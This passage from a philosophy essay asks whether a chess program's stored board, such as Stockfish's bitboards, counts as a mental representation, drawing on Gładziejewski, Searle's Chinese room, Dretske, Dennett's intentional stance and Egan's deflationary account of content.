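The update satisfies the requirement more clearly than anything else in the program, because the program's choices depend on the match between *f* and the rules. If a faulty update set the bit for a4 but did not clear the bit for a1, every rook move would seem to give White an extra rook, and the search would favor rook moves for no good reason.

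### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski tries to turn Ramsey's challenge into conditions that engineers or neuroscientists could check. He proposes that a mechanism contains a representation if one of its parts corresponds in structure to something, guides action, and can do so when that thing is absent, and if the mechanism can detect when that part is wrong. He chose these conditions because ordinary maps meet them. He claims that they are jointly sufficient, but not that each is necessary.

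The update equation covers the structural condition, provided that the correspondence helps to explain the program's success.

To guide action, the record needs a consumer that has no direct contact with the thing represented and works properly only if the record matches that thing. The consumer is the steering wheel in the grooved car, and the move generator together with the search in a chess program. One can test this dependence by changing a bit in the record or by secretly moving a piece on the real board. Either change destroys the match, and the program starts to choose bad or even illegal moves.

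Gładziejewski distinguishes two levels of *decoupled use*, which means using a state when the situation it stands for is absent or merely possible. The groove is weakly decoupled because neither it nor the steering wheel is causally connected to the track, although the car as a whole is on the track while it uses the groove. For strong decoupling, the whole system must be able to use the state without any connection to what it represents. He imagines a car that carries a miniature car and track, tests differently shaped grooves on them, and picks the best one before it sets off.

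A chess program does something very close to this when it compares the positions that would follow from moving a rook to a4 or to a7 while the rook is still on a1. The program has no causal connection to those positions, because they do not exist. Its record of the current position is only weakly decoupled while it waits for a move, but the records it makes during a search are strongly decoupled.

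Chess programs do worst on the condition of error detection, which Gładziejewski takes from the philosopher Mark Bickhard. Bickhard argued that a system can't step outside itself to compare its representations with the world. It has to notice that an action has failed, or predict what its sensors should report and look for a discrepancy. Losing a game is weak evidence of a faulty record, since a program with a perfect record can still be outplayed. A move that is impossible according to the record is much better evidence. Suppose the program missed the rook's move to a4, and its opponent then reports a move from a4 to a7. The record has no piece on a4, so a program that checks incoming moves against its own list of legal moves can conclude that something has gone wrong.

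Stockfish's internal checks test for conflicts within the record and do not use feedback from the game, so they are not the kind of detection Gładziejewski has in mind. A program that accepted every new position without checking it would fail his fourth condition altogether. It would be odd to conclude that its search involved no representation, and his account doesn't require that conclusion, since he holds that not every condition is necessary.

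### Why searching needs a stand-in

This view relies heavily on decoupled use, and Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued independently for its importance in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They were replying to researchers who hoped to explain intelligent behaviour without internal representations. They argued that those researchers had succeeded on tasks in which the relevant part of the world is present and can guide behaviour directly. Other tasks, which they called "representation-hungry", either involve things that are absent, nonexistent or merely possible, or require a system to respond alike to situations that have little in common physically.

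A chess robot with a camera could look at the board before every move and keep no record of the pieces. It might even play by fixed reactions, such as capturing any undefended piece. But the robot can't see from the current board whether a rook has moved and returned, which affects castling, or what the position would be after the rook goes to a4 and the Black king replies. In a serious game, a player who touches a piece has to move it, so the robot needs something other than the board to try moves on.

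Chess also involves the other kind of task, since positions in which Black is about to be checkmated share no single arrangement of pieces. This supports the idea of a model less strongly, because a system might learn to sort such positions without working through any moves.

Clark and Toribio's argument makes it very plausible that a program that plans ahead has some internal stand-in for the game, but it doesn't prove that the stand-in must share the game's structure. Morgan agrees that explanations that don't appeal to representation have worked best for fairly simple skills of perception and movement. He adds that if one of them worked for planning, we might just conclude that we had found a new kind of representation.

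### Whether a model is only an elaborate receptor

Morgan nevertheless criticizes the stricter view. He argues that once we spell out what receptors and structural representations are, anything that fits one description also fits the other.

The governor shows why this is hard to dismiss. Take a weight on a light arm of length *l*, hinged at the spindle. If the spindle turns steadily at Ω radians a second, fast enough to lift the arm, the arm settles at an angle θ from the vertical given by

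$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,\Omega^2}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For an arm half a metre long, speeds of 5, 6 and 7 radians a second give angles of about 38, 57 and 66 degrees. A higher speed always goes with a wider angle, so the order of the angles matches the order of the speeds. That is enough for O'Brien and Opie's definition. The governor exploits the match too, because arms that fell as the engine sped up would open the valve when they should close it.

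Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro make a milder claim, summed up in the title of their paper, *Structural and indicator representations: a difference in degree, not kind* (2020). A switch with two settings corresponds to very little, the governor's arms to a range of speeds, and a chess record to an enormous number of positions. It is hard to see where on this scale a receptor would turn into a model.

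Defenders can accept all of this about structure and still point to a difference in how the states change. In the update equation, the function *f* gives the next record from the previous record and a proposed move. The governor has no counterpart to *f*. Its arms reach a new angle only because the engine drives them there, and they drop if someone disconnects the spindle.

This is a good reply, but another of Morgan's examples shows that it needs a further step. He argues that structural representations occur even in plants, which have circadian clocks. A plant's clock keeps roughly to a 24-hour cycle for days in constant light or darkness, so its states follow the course of the day without being driven by the sun. The clock has something like an *f* of its own. Morgan allows that it may be a genuine representation, but he denies that anything about it is distinctively mental. He thinks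 people see a gap between receptors and structural representations because they are really thinking of the mental models used in memory and imagination.

Unlike the plant's update, the chess program's takes a move as an input. From the same record, the program can try a move to a4 or to a7 and compare the results, whereas the plant's clock can only advance to the next hour. Nirshberg and Shapiro could point out that the number of alternatives a system can consider is a matter of degree. But a system that can follow only one course has nothing to compare, so it can't use its model to choose.

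| Device | Structure matches its subject | Can change without its subject | Can compare alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's governor | Yes | No | No |
| Plant's circadian clock | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess program during a search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The problem with this defence is that shared structure was supposed to separate models from receptors, but the governor has some of it too. The governor still differs from a model in that it cannot try things out.

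Facchin challenges the stricter view by arguing that at least some receptors satisfy all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. Since receptors fail Ramsey's test, structural representations as Gładziejewski defines them must fail it too.

A digital thermostat illustrates the worry. Suppose it measures the temperature every ten minutes, stores the number, and uses it to control the furnace until the next measurement. The stored numbers have the same order as the temperatures, and they guide the furnace. Between measurements, the stored number has no causal contact with the air, so it is weakly decoupled. If the room doesn't warm up as it should, the thermostat reports a fault. All four conditions seem to hold, yet the stored number appears only to relay the temperature to the furnace after a delay.

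It seems better to demand strong decoupling, which Gładziejewski describes but does not require, than to accept that the thermostat represents the temperature, which would make the stricter view less strict. The thermostat has no way to use its number for a temperature that the room might have tomorrow, whereas a chess program constantly uses its stored board for positions that might arise later. Facchin's objection therefore weakens Gładziejewski's minimum standard more than it weakens the case for chess programs.

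Another response is to defend the claim that receptors represent. *Representation Re-construed* proposes that we ascribe natural representations only to systems that we construe as organisms. This would exclude thermostats and guns without excluding the receptors in an animal's brain. But whether a chess program's record counts as a representation would then depend on whether anyone regards the program as something like an organism, which seems to have little to do with how the program searches.

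Ramsey's test ultimately depends on a comparison with things we already call representations. For a chess program, the obvious comparison is a spare chess set. A player can study a game in progress by setting up the position on a second board, trying out moves, and putting the pieces back. We would call the second board a representation of the game. The program does the same with bits, and the grooved car suggests that a mechanism can use a stand-in without understanding it. But the comparison will not persuade someone who thinks the second board represents the game only because the player means it to.

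## The view that the meaning belongs to programmers and players

When a player tries out moves on a spare chess set, the wooden rook stands for the rook in the game because the player has decided that it does. A salt cellar would do just as well. The philosopher John Searle thought that everything in a chess program's memory gets its meaning in the same way. On his view, the number 17 stands for a rook on a1 and a king on e1 only because people use it to. Fred Dretske reached a similar verdict on programmed machines, but his reason concerned how their parts got their functions. Unlike Searle's reason, it allows that the states of a machine that learns might have meaning of their own.

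### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had programs that answered questions about short stories, and some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested the claim by imagining that he did the computer's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rule book for choosing which symbols to hand back in response to others. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes, but the rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

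Ten years later, Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out as axioms. His conclusion there is that programs are not enough to produce minds. Applied to a stored chess position, the argument goes like this:

1. Form alone defines a program, meaning the shapes of its symbols and the rules for changing them.
2. Form is not enough for meaning.
3. So running a program does not by itself give its symbols any meaning.
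4. Nothing else about an ordinary computer gives them meaning.
5. So whatever meaning they have comes from the people who program and use the computer.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support step 2. He adds that the man in the room might treat the symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone looking through the window might read them as stock-market predictions. The symbols and rules are the same under each interpretation, so Searle infers that the symbols have none of these meanings in themselves.

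Step 4 is not one of Searle's axioms, but he needs something like it, because step 3 allows that a computer's symbols might get their meaning from something other than the program, such as a connection with the world. Some of his critics proposed making this connection by putting the computer in a robot with a television camera and motors, so that its symbols would depend on real objects. Searle replied that the man could sit inside the robot too. Signals from the camera would reach him as more symbols, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera. Searle also pointed out that anyone who makes this suggestion has conceded that handling symbols is not enough.

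Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as one. He left open whether people might one day build a thinking machine out of other materials, but he thought such a machine would have to do more than run a program.

### Deep Blue and the chess room

Searle turned to chess after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had written in a book that one could say Deep Blue was thinking through the implications of each move. Searle's review, "I Married a Computer" (The New York Review of Books, April 1999), argued that only Kasparov was literally playing chess. Kasparov was consciously looking at a board and trying to work out a move, while Deep Blue had "a bunch of meaningless symbols" that its programmers used to represent the positions of the pieces. Searle wrote that, as far as the computer was concerned, the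 symbols could just as well have represented baseball plays or dance steps.

He then gave a chess version of the Chinese room. A man who doesn't know how to play chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a board. He looks up what to do in a book and passes other symbols back. If the book is good enough, he wins, and people outside the room conclude that he understands chess, although he understands nothing of it.

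The set-up is older than Searle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the chess program Turing wrote on paper needed a human operator, who could have followed its instructions without knowing they had anything to do with chess.

Searle's view applies to numbers as well as to pieces. He argues that Deep Blue wasn't thinking about numbers either, because it had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for them. On this view, Stockfish's memory contains electrical charges that people interpret as the number 17, and they interpret that number as a set of squares.

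Searle bases this view on a distinction between features that things have whatever anyone thinks about them, such as the mass of a mountain or a molecule, and *observer-relative* features, which depend on how people treat things. A piece of paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one, and Searle considers computation observer-relative too. Elsewhere he even claimed that the molecules in a wall could be interpreted as running a word processor.

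But a dollar bill really is a dollar bill, and a shopkeeper who denies it is wrong. Searle likewise accepts that Deep Blue's programmers used its symbols to represent chess positions, but he denies that the machine itself represented them. His "no" is therefore narrower than it first sounds, and its importance depends on what we want to know about the stored board.

### Original and derived meaning

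Philosophers usually put Searle's point in terms of two kinds of meaning. A written sentence has only *derived meaning*, which people assign to it, while a thought has *original meaning*. If Kasparov believes that his rook is on a1, his belief is about the rook whether or not anybody interprets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers accept the distinction, including Jerry Fodor, who disagreed with Searle about much else.

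Searle uses the distinction to explain why we say that a machine such as an automatic door "knows" when to open. He argues that because our tools extend our purposes, we describe them in terms that literally apply only to us.

But some things that lack minds don't get their subject from an interpreter. A photograph of Turing is a photograph of him because light from him produced it, even if everyone who sees it thinks it shows somebody else.

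A chess program's record of the current position is partly like this. The moves of a particular game set its bits, so a person who took 17 for the price of a book would be misreading it. But the comparison fails for the records made during a search, because no rook on a4 caused the number 16,777,232. Those records are the best reason to call the program's board a model, and such a causal history can't explain their meaning.

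### Where Dretske puts a programmed board

Dretske did not think that meaning has to come from a conscious interpreter. In his theory, a state represents what it has the job of indicating, and everything depends on where the job comes from. *The Nature of Consciousness* describes the three types of system that he distinguished:

| System | What connects a state with its subject | Where its job comes from |
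|---|---|---|
| Symbols, such as marks on a map or a salt cellar used as a rook | People's decision | People |
| Gauges, such as a fuel gauge | A causal connection | People |
| Natural systems, such as an animal's senses | A causal connection | The system itself |

Dretske classes both symbols and gauges as conventional systems. A programmed board resembles both, since its record of the current position changes when the opponent moves, much as a gauge responds to what it measures, while the records the program makes during a search are closer to symbols. A programmer decided what the bits were for in both kinds of record, so their meaning is derived. Dretske also agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add and that people use them to add.

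Stockfish differs from a natural system in why its states have the effects they do. The White bitboard stops the move generator from producing captures of White's own pieces because programmers decided that bit 0 would stand for a1 and wrote every routine to match. The explanation therefore depends on what the programmers knew about chess.

Suppose a bird eats an orange butterfly and finds it disgusting. A brain state that occurs when the bird sees butterflies of that kind then begins to make the bird turn away. The state comes to control the bird's behaviour because of what it indicates, without anyone assigning it that function. Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, therefore held that internal structures get their content from the information-carrying role they acquire during learning.

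A machine could in principle acquire states in the same way. Suppose a chess program contains a bit that no programmer has given a purpose, and the bit happens to be 1 whenever the queens are off the board. A procedure adjusts the program after each game. A king can usually advance more safely without queens on the board, so the program does better when this bit prompts it to advance the king, and the adjustments strengthen that link. The bit then affects the program's moves because of what it indicates. People chose winning as the goal, but they didn't choose the bit or decide what it would stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that Dretske's account would apparently allow artificial systems to have original meaning if they acquired the right history by learning.

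This wouldn't apply to Stockfish's bitboards, because programmers fixed their format in advance. It would matter for a network whose record of the board formed during training, though Searle would reject that case too. He argued in his review that a neural network can't compute anything that an ordinary symbol-manipulating machine can't, so a man with a rule book could carry out the same computation.

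Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, quotes Dretske as holding that a system has something like meaning only if it has the power to misrepresent. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, objects that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't secure that power. If a harmless orange butterfly makes the bird turn away, we want to say the bird made a mistake. But its learning may fit "orange butterfly" as well as "disgusting butterfly", and if the meaning is "orange butterfly", the bird made no mistake.

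The account also makes meaning depend heavily on the past. Dretske accepted that if lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of a person, the copy would have no beliefs, because it would have no history of learning. Similarly, two chess programs could be identical bit for bit, though one was written by a programmer and the other produced entirely by learning. They would play the same moves, but Dretske would have to say that the board has original meaning only in the program that learned. That may correctly answer whose meaning it is, but it can't help explain how either program plays.

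### Whether the man in the room is the right place to look

The most common objection to Searle is that the whole system understands, including the rule book and the notes as well as the man in the room. Kurzweil made this reply in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1999. He wrote that the man acts only as the central processing unit, the part of a computer that carries out instructions, and that the understanding is spread over the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. Kurzweil added that he understands English although none of his neurons do.

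Searle answered that this missed the point. The man fails to understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, and neither does the whole computer. Searle had already given a longer answer in 1980, in which the man memorises the rule book and does all the calculations in his head. Searle argued that the man then contains the entire system but still doesn't understand.

Several philosophers have denied that this follows. They hold that the man who memorises the program is running a second mind, and that he has no more access to its thoughts than to the workings of his own visual system. Searle found this absurd. He pointed out that one can also describe a stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks that a stomach understands anything. His example is a fair reason not to credit every system with a mind, but it doesn't prove that the man must be aware of everything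 that goes on in him. Searle's answer depends heavily on that assumption, which the systems reply had denied from the start.

We can also ask the more modest question of whether anything in the chess room represents the position. Suppose the man keeps the White bitboard, 17, on a slip of paper. In the game outside, White's rook moves to a4. The man should change the number to 16,777,232, but he miscopies it and leaves out the king. From then on, the room's replies take no account of White's king, and the room starts to lose. As with the program that always left out a rook, the mismatch with the board explains the losses. The man's lack of understanding doesn't explain them, because he understood nothing when the room was winning either.

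If he memorised the slip instead, he would have a false record of a chess position in his head without knowing what it was. This is no stranger than a courier memorising a message in a code he can't read. Searle would say that the message gets its meaning from the people at either end, and for the courier that is obviously true. But in the chess room, nobody at either end ever reads the number, and it also guides the next move.

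### Whether human meaning is derived too

Dennett rejects the contrast between derived and original meaning. He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until then only by hibernating in a capsule. This person builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years. Nobody can foresee what the robot will meet, so it is designed to gather information and form its own plans. On Searle's view, the robot's states have only derived meaning because the robot exists to serve its builder's purposes. But biologists describe animals in much the same way, as machines that natural selection has built to preserve genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's meaning is derived because something else designed it for an end, then our meaning is derived too.

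Defenders of original meaning can reply that natural selection has no thoughts, and so has no meaning to pass on. When a programmer decides that bit 0 stands for a1, she already has a thought about a1, and the bit gets its meaning from that thought. Calling human meaning "derived" from natural selection therefore uses the word in a new sense.

The reply is correct, but it concedes that a process without thoughts can produce states that are about things, by giving them work to do. Anyone who accepts this can no longer argue that a board record lacks meaning simply because a machine contains only physical parts. They can still argue that the record's job came from people's intentions and the brain's did not, which Dretske thought was the decisive difference. Searle couldn't give the same reply, because he thought that meaning depends on consciousness, or at least on the possibility of it, and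 a history of selection doesn't make anything conscious.

### Understanding and representing

Dennett also accused Searle of confusing the claim that symbol manipulation can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce consciousness of meaning. The example of the man in the chess room supports the second claim, because he isn't conscious of what his symbols mean. Showing that the symbols mean nothing takes a further argument.

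A map can represent a coastline, and get it wrong, without understanding anything. Searle could accept this, since he would say that the map's meaning is derived. But then Deep Blue's lack of understanding is no reason to deny that its stored board represents a position. Searle's argument is very effective against Kurzweil's suggestion that Deep Blue was thinking about chess. He has to rely on the claim that the stored board's meaning is derived when he answers the weaker view that the board is about the game and can be wrong about it, and derived meaning is enough to make a map right or wrong.

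A stored board also depends on people less than a map does. A map guides nobody until somebody reads it. If two copies of Stockfish play each other in an empty office, each reads its own record millions of times a second, and a fault in one record can make that copy lose. Searle would say that "the game" is something we read into the machines, and he would have a point, since chess exists only because people invented it. But money depends on people in the same way, and a bank's computer can still hold the wrong balance for an account that nobody has looked at in years.

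## The view that representation is a way of explaining the machine

Searle and Dretske wanted to know where a machine's states get their meaning. Daniel Dennett started instead from how people predict a chess computer's moves when they play against it. They try to work out what a sensible player would do in its place. If this method predicts the moves well enough, Dennett thinks, the computer has beliefs about the game. The philosopher Frances Egan is more interested in what happens inside the machine. She thinks a theory of it should describe the causes of its behaviour mathematically, and that talk of rooks and squares is a commentary people add to connect those causes with chess.

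### Three ways to predict one move

Suppose a program is playing White, with a king on e1 and a rook on a1. Black has a king on e8 and an undefended queen that has just moved from d7 to a4. The program has ten legal moves, and taking the queen with the rook is obviously the best. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a chess computer will do.

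From the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of nature to the state of the hardware, tracing every charge and current until a move appears on the screen. This would work in principle, and it is the only stance from which one can predict a breakdown, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to trace them all.

From the *design stance*, one assumes that each part does its job. Someone who has read the code knows that the program lists the legal moves and scores the resulting positions. With Shannon's formula and a search of one move, taking the queen scores 6.4, because it leads to the position from the earlier example with the rook on a4. Every other move leaves White with a rook against a queen, four points behind in material. The program will therefore take the queen, unless it is broken.

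Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the machine as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and where the pieces are, and so predicts that it will take the queen. This prediction requires no knowledge of the code, but it is riskier, since the program may be badly designed or the best move may be too hard for the person to find. Dennett later estimated that in chess the stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves, which is enough in this position.

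Dennett (1971) thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs. An opponent will make the same prediction whether he calls them beliefs, information or "Intentional whatnots". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. His example is a chess computer that won't take a knight because it knows there is a line of play that would then lose its rook.

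On this account, how the program stores the board matters very little. Someone who predicts that the rook will take the queen would make the same prediction whether the program used Shannon's array, bitboards or a format nobody has thought of. Dennett accepts that a successful prediction of this kind therefore does not confirm any particular theory of how the machine is designed.

But Dennett requires more than storage. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses its information only in a weak sense, and Dennett says the computer must possess its information in a stronger sense. If a program kept a perfect record of the board but never consulted it, we could not predict its moves any better by assuming that it knew where the queen was.

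This account explains mistakes by false beliefs. Suppose the program never received the message that the queen had moved, so its record still has the queen on d7. A queen on d7 could capture a rook on a4, so a program that considers Black's replies will avoid moving its rook to a4, the one square where the rook should go. A surprised opponent will probably suspect that the program doesn't know where the queen is before concluding that it can't play chess. Dennett says we do the same with people. When our predictions about them fail, we first revise our view of what they know, and only later question whether they are rational.

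### Patterns that anyone could miss

This may seem to make the machine's beliefs depend on the observer. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tries to show that a pattern can be real even if it can be discovered only from a certain point of view.

His simplest example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, but a few dots are the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. It is much shorter to give the rule for the stripes and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one dot, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so nine wrong dots would add only about 90 bits to the rule. Dennett, who borrows the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, counts a pattern as real if it allows a saving of this kind:

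$$\text{length of rule} + \text{length of exceptions} < \text{length of full list}$$

The saving exists whether or not anyone has noticed it.

He then uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, to discuss chess. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other cell turns off or stays off. This rule is enough to build a general-purpose computer, which can run a chess program. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across.

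An observer of this screen could see every cell and would know the only law that governs them. She could predict the next chess move perfectly by calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Or she could find out how the cells encode chess moves and then work out White's best move. The second method takes far less calculation, but it can fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and wreck it. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett as saying that Martians who could predict all human movements by physics alone would still miss "something perfectly objective" if they never saw us as having beliefs.

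Dennett also argues that a real pattern has causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, and we predict this better from what passers-by can read than from the colour of the letters.

The argument is convincing, but it allows two real patterns to conflict. One observer of the program that brought its queen out early might say it believes this is good play, while another treats the early queen moves as occasional noise in an otherwise sound player. Both could predict well enough to make money by betting on its moves. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about which observer has found the program's real beliefs. Cummins instead looked for an answer in what the machine constructs while it runs.

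### Same moves, different machinery

Once the rook has taken the queen, White has a winning ending with a king and rook against a bare king. One program could finish the game by searching. Another could use a table that lists a move for every position in this ending. If the table contained the moves the search would choose, nobody could tell the programs apart by their play, and the intentional stance would work equally well on both. But only the searching program makes records of positions that might arise. The other needs a record of the current position only to look up its move.

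Dennett knew that his view had this consequence. In his example of Mary, Ruth and Sally, outlined in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, Ruth has the same inner design as Mary, while Sally has a different one that produces the same behaviour. Dennett counts all three as the same intentional system. *Real Patterns* gives a reason for this. Dennett made one set of striped pictures by printing perfect stripes and adding noise. He made another by scattering dots in loose clusters, then repeatedly changing small groups of neighbouring dots to their majority colour until edges appeared. He argues that even with good evidence about which process made a picture, it can be rational to ignore it and just say "stripes".

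This is sensible advice for an opponent, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know why the program's moves are good. The searching program chooses well because its records match the positions the rules allow, while the other relies on whoever worked out its table. Suppose the players agreed that a rook could move at most three squares. A programmer could change the searching program's routines for rook moves and it would carry on, but someone would have to work out the other program's table again. Dennett could reply that someone taking the intentional stance would notice the difference too, since only one program would still play like an agent who knows the rules. He would be right, but the stance doesn't explain why the programs would now play differently.

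Dennett wrote in 1971 that intentional explanation is empty as psychology because it assumes the rationality that psychology should explain. A theorist who calls an internal state a "message" takes out what he calls a loan of intelligence, because a message needs a reader. The theorist repays the loan by giving an explanation that doesn't rely on an intelligent reader, as Ramsey later demanded.

We can fully explain how the move generator uses the White bitboard without assuming that anything in the process understands chess. The generator only flips bits and intersects sets of squares, even though it is natural to say that the number 17 "tells" it where White's pieces are.

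Dennett's account therefore leaves the difference between search and table to the design stance. It is an account of when a whole machine believes that the queen is on a4, so it can't settle by itself whether the 64 particular bits of a stored board represent anything. That depends on what we should say once we have explained how the machine works without presupposing intelligence. Dennett hints at an answer in *Real Patterns*, where he remarks that a sailor does better off the coast of Maine with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart accurately represents the coast. The searching program's records seem to help it in much the same way.

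### Egan's two mappings

Egan thinks a theory that no longer relied on unexplained assumptions would leave out rooks and squares. She starts with a machine that adds. A physical system adds if we can map its states to numbers so that going into the state for *n* and then the state for *m* causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*.

The same kind of definition fits the operation that updates a bitboard. Write ⊕ for flipping, in one number, every bit that is 1 in another. Let *I* be a mapping from patterns of charge to numbers. A circuit that takes patterns *p* and *q* and produces pattern *r* computes this operation, under the mapping *I*, if it always satisfies

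$$I(r) = I(p) \oplus I(q)$$

When the rook moves from a1 to a4, *p* is the pattern for 17 and *q* is the pattern with only the bits for a1 and a4 set, which is 1 + 16,777,216 = 16,777,217. The result is 17 ⊕ 16,777,217 = 16,777,232.

The first mapping assigns numbers without reference to chess, and a second mapping links those numbers to pieces and squares. Egan calls what the first mapping assigns *mathematical content* and what the second assigns *cognitive content*.

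| Memory cells that hold a charge | Mathematical content | Cognitive content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 17 | White has pieces on a1 and e1 |
| 0 and 24 | 16,777,217 | A White piece goes from a1 to a4 |
| 4 and 24 | 16,777,232 | White has pieces on a4 and e1 |

Egan developed this account for theories of the brain. One of her examples is a theory of how we reach for things, in which part of the brain subtracts the hand's position from the object's. A mariner could do the same subtraction to find the course to a buried treasure. Similarly, the ⊕ circuit could control a panel of 64 lamps, and 17 would then mean that two of them were lit. The mathematical description stays the same in every setting, so Egan puts it in what she calls the theory proper.

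The theory proper also has to explain why the calculation is useful. Egan calls this part the *ecological component* in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. It consists of general facts about the system's normal surroundings. For a chess program, one such fact would be that its record normally changes when a player moves a piece.

Egan treats cognitive content as part of an *intentional gloss*, a description that a theorist chooses to suit her purpose. She might say that a state of a frog's brain represents a fly. "Food" might be better for explaining how the state helps the frog survive, and "small dark moving thing" for explaining how the mechanism catches prey. Egan thinks no physical relation makes one of these the correct content. The same state could have had a different content, or none, in another setting.

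Egan, in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), holds that talk of representations does pick out real causes of behaviour, and that only the content is a gloss. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains the book's comparison with measurement. Air at 20 °C doesn't contain the number 20, but the number is useful because temperatures and numbers share a structure. By the same reasoning, calling a pattern of charge "17" needn't mean that the machine contains a number. Orlandi wonders whether mathematical content is then content at all, and this does look like a weak point in the terminology. Egan can give up the word "content" here without changing much, because she already says there is little point in asking whether the brain's states really represent particular vectors.

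### Computation without content

Joe Dewhurst goes further than Egan, arguing that we don't even need the numbers to say what a machine computes. He argues against Mark Sprevak, who defends what he calls the received view, that a physical process counts as a computation only if it has representational content. In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst discusses Sprevak's example of a circuit that produces 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the circuit computes AND. If 5 volts stands for 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the same circuit computes OR. Sprevak concludes that we need content to say which of the two the circuit computes.

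A row of 64 such circuits can intersect two bitboards to find White's rooks. Reversing the reading changes neither the voltages nor the chess the program plays. Each bitboard then lists the squares where its pieces are *not*, and the circuits take the union of the two lists, which gives every square without a White rook.

Dewhurst agrees that the voltages don't determine whether the circuit computes AND or OR, but he denies that we have to decide which it computes. Following the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, he identifies a computation by how a mechanism's parts process different types of digit, and a voltage can be a digit of some type without standing for a number. This view has unwelcome consequences. Sprevak imagines a chess computer and a computer that predicts the stock market, with the same internal structure. Dewhurst has to say that they perform the same computation. He must also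 say that two machines with very different internal structures perform different computations, even if they give the same answers. A program with Shannon's array and one with bitboards would then probably perform different computations.

Those seem acceptable consequences for a theory of computation. Dewhurst also claims that a computer's states represent things only relative to an outside observer, but his argument for this is weaker. He uses Dennett's example of a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas, because the coins have the same size, shape and weight. He says that what the machine's coin-detecting state represents depends on things outside the machine, such as which country it is in. But which country a machine is in doesn't depend on an observer. What a stored board represents could likewise depend on which game the program is connected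 to without depending on an observer. Dewhurst describes his case as only the beginning of an argument, and allows that all computers might turn out to have representational content. His better-supported conclusion is that having such content isn't what makes them computers.

### When the record is wrong

If cognitive content is only a gloss, its success in predicting mistakes is surprising. For example, the program that missed the queen's move to a4 still has the queen on d7 in its record. Knowing only that, we can predict that it will keep its rook away from a4.

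Egan answers that the theory proper already makes this prediction. The bits for a queen on d7 lead the move generator to list a capture on a4, and the search gives the rook's move to a4 a low score. Every circuit still computes its usual function. According to the ecological component, the record normally changes when the queen moves. This time it didn't, so the usual calculation no longer produces good chess. Saying that the program "misrepresents" the position classifies this run as a failure. Egan accepts that it is a mistake, but only relative to the task of playing chess.

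A reader of Egan's blog post objected that theorists must interpret a system before they can decide which facts about its surroundings matter. Calling something a chess program already describes it in terms of a task. Egan replied that we do describe the ability we want to explain in those terms, but the explanation needn't use them. She is right that describing the ability this way doesn't require us to explain it this way. We can ask why a program plays legal chess and get an answer entirely about how bits flip and which rules those flips match.

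Realists think that the content is really there. On their behalf, Orlandi raises the harder question of why this gloss works when others fail. Reading the bits as baseball plays wouldn't help anyone predict that the rook will avoid a4. Egan can point to how the program uses the bits and to their usual connection with the pieces. But the records made during a search have no such connection, so to explain why they are useful, her theory has to include the fact that the program's updates match the rules of chess. It then includes nearly everything that Gładziejewski and Shea require of a model, without calling any of it "content".

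Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that this problem is general. Deflationary accounts, such as those that treat content as a gloss, in his view either misdescribe what scientists do, collapse into realism, or collapse into the denial that there are representations. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* takes the last option, and argues that if the deflationary arguments are sound, we have reason to think that some cognition has no content. For a chess program, realism seems the more natural conclusion, because the match between records and positions explains so much of what the program does.

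Egan would still deny that the match picks out a single content. A 1 at bit 0 of the White bitboard could mean that White has a piece on a1, or just that White's other pieces may not move there. The move generator would work the same way under either reading. Orlandi replies that uncertainty about exactly what a state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing, and that some readings fit the whole system better than others. The program also intersects this bitboard with the rook bitboard to count White's rooks, which is easier to explain if the White bitboard records where White's pieces are than if it only lists squares they may not enter.

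## What settles which position the stored state is about

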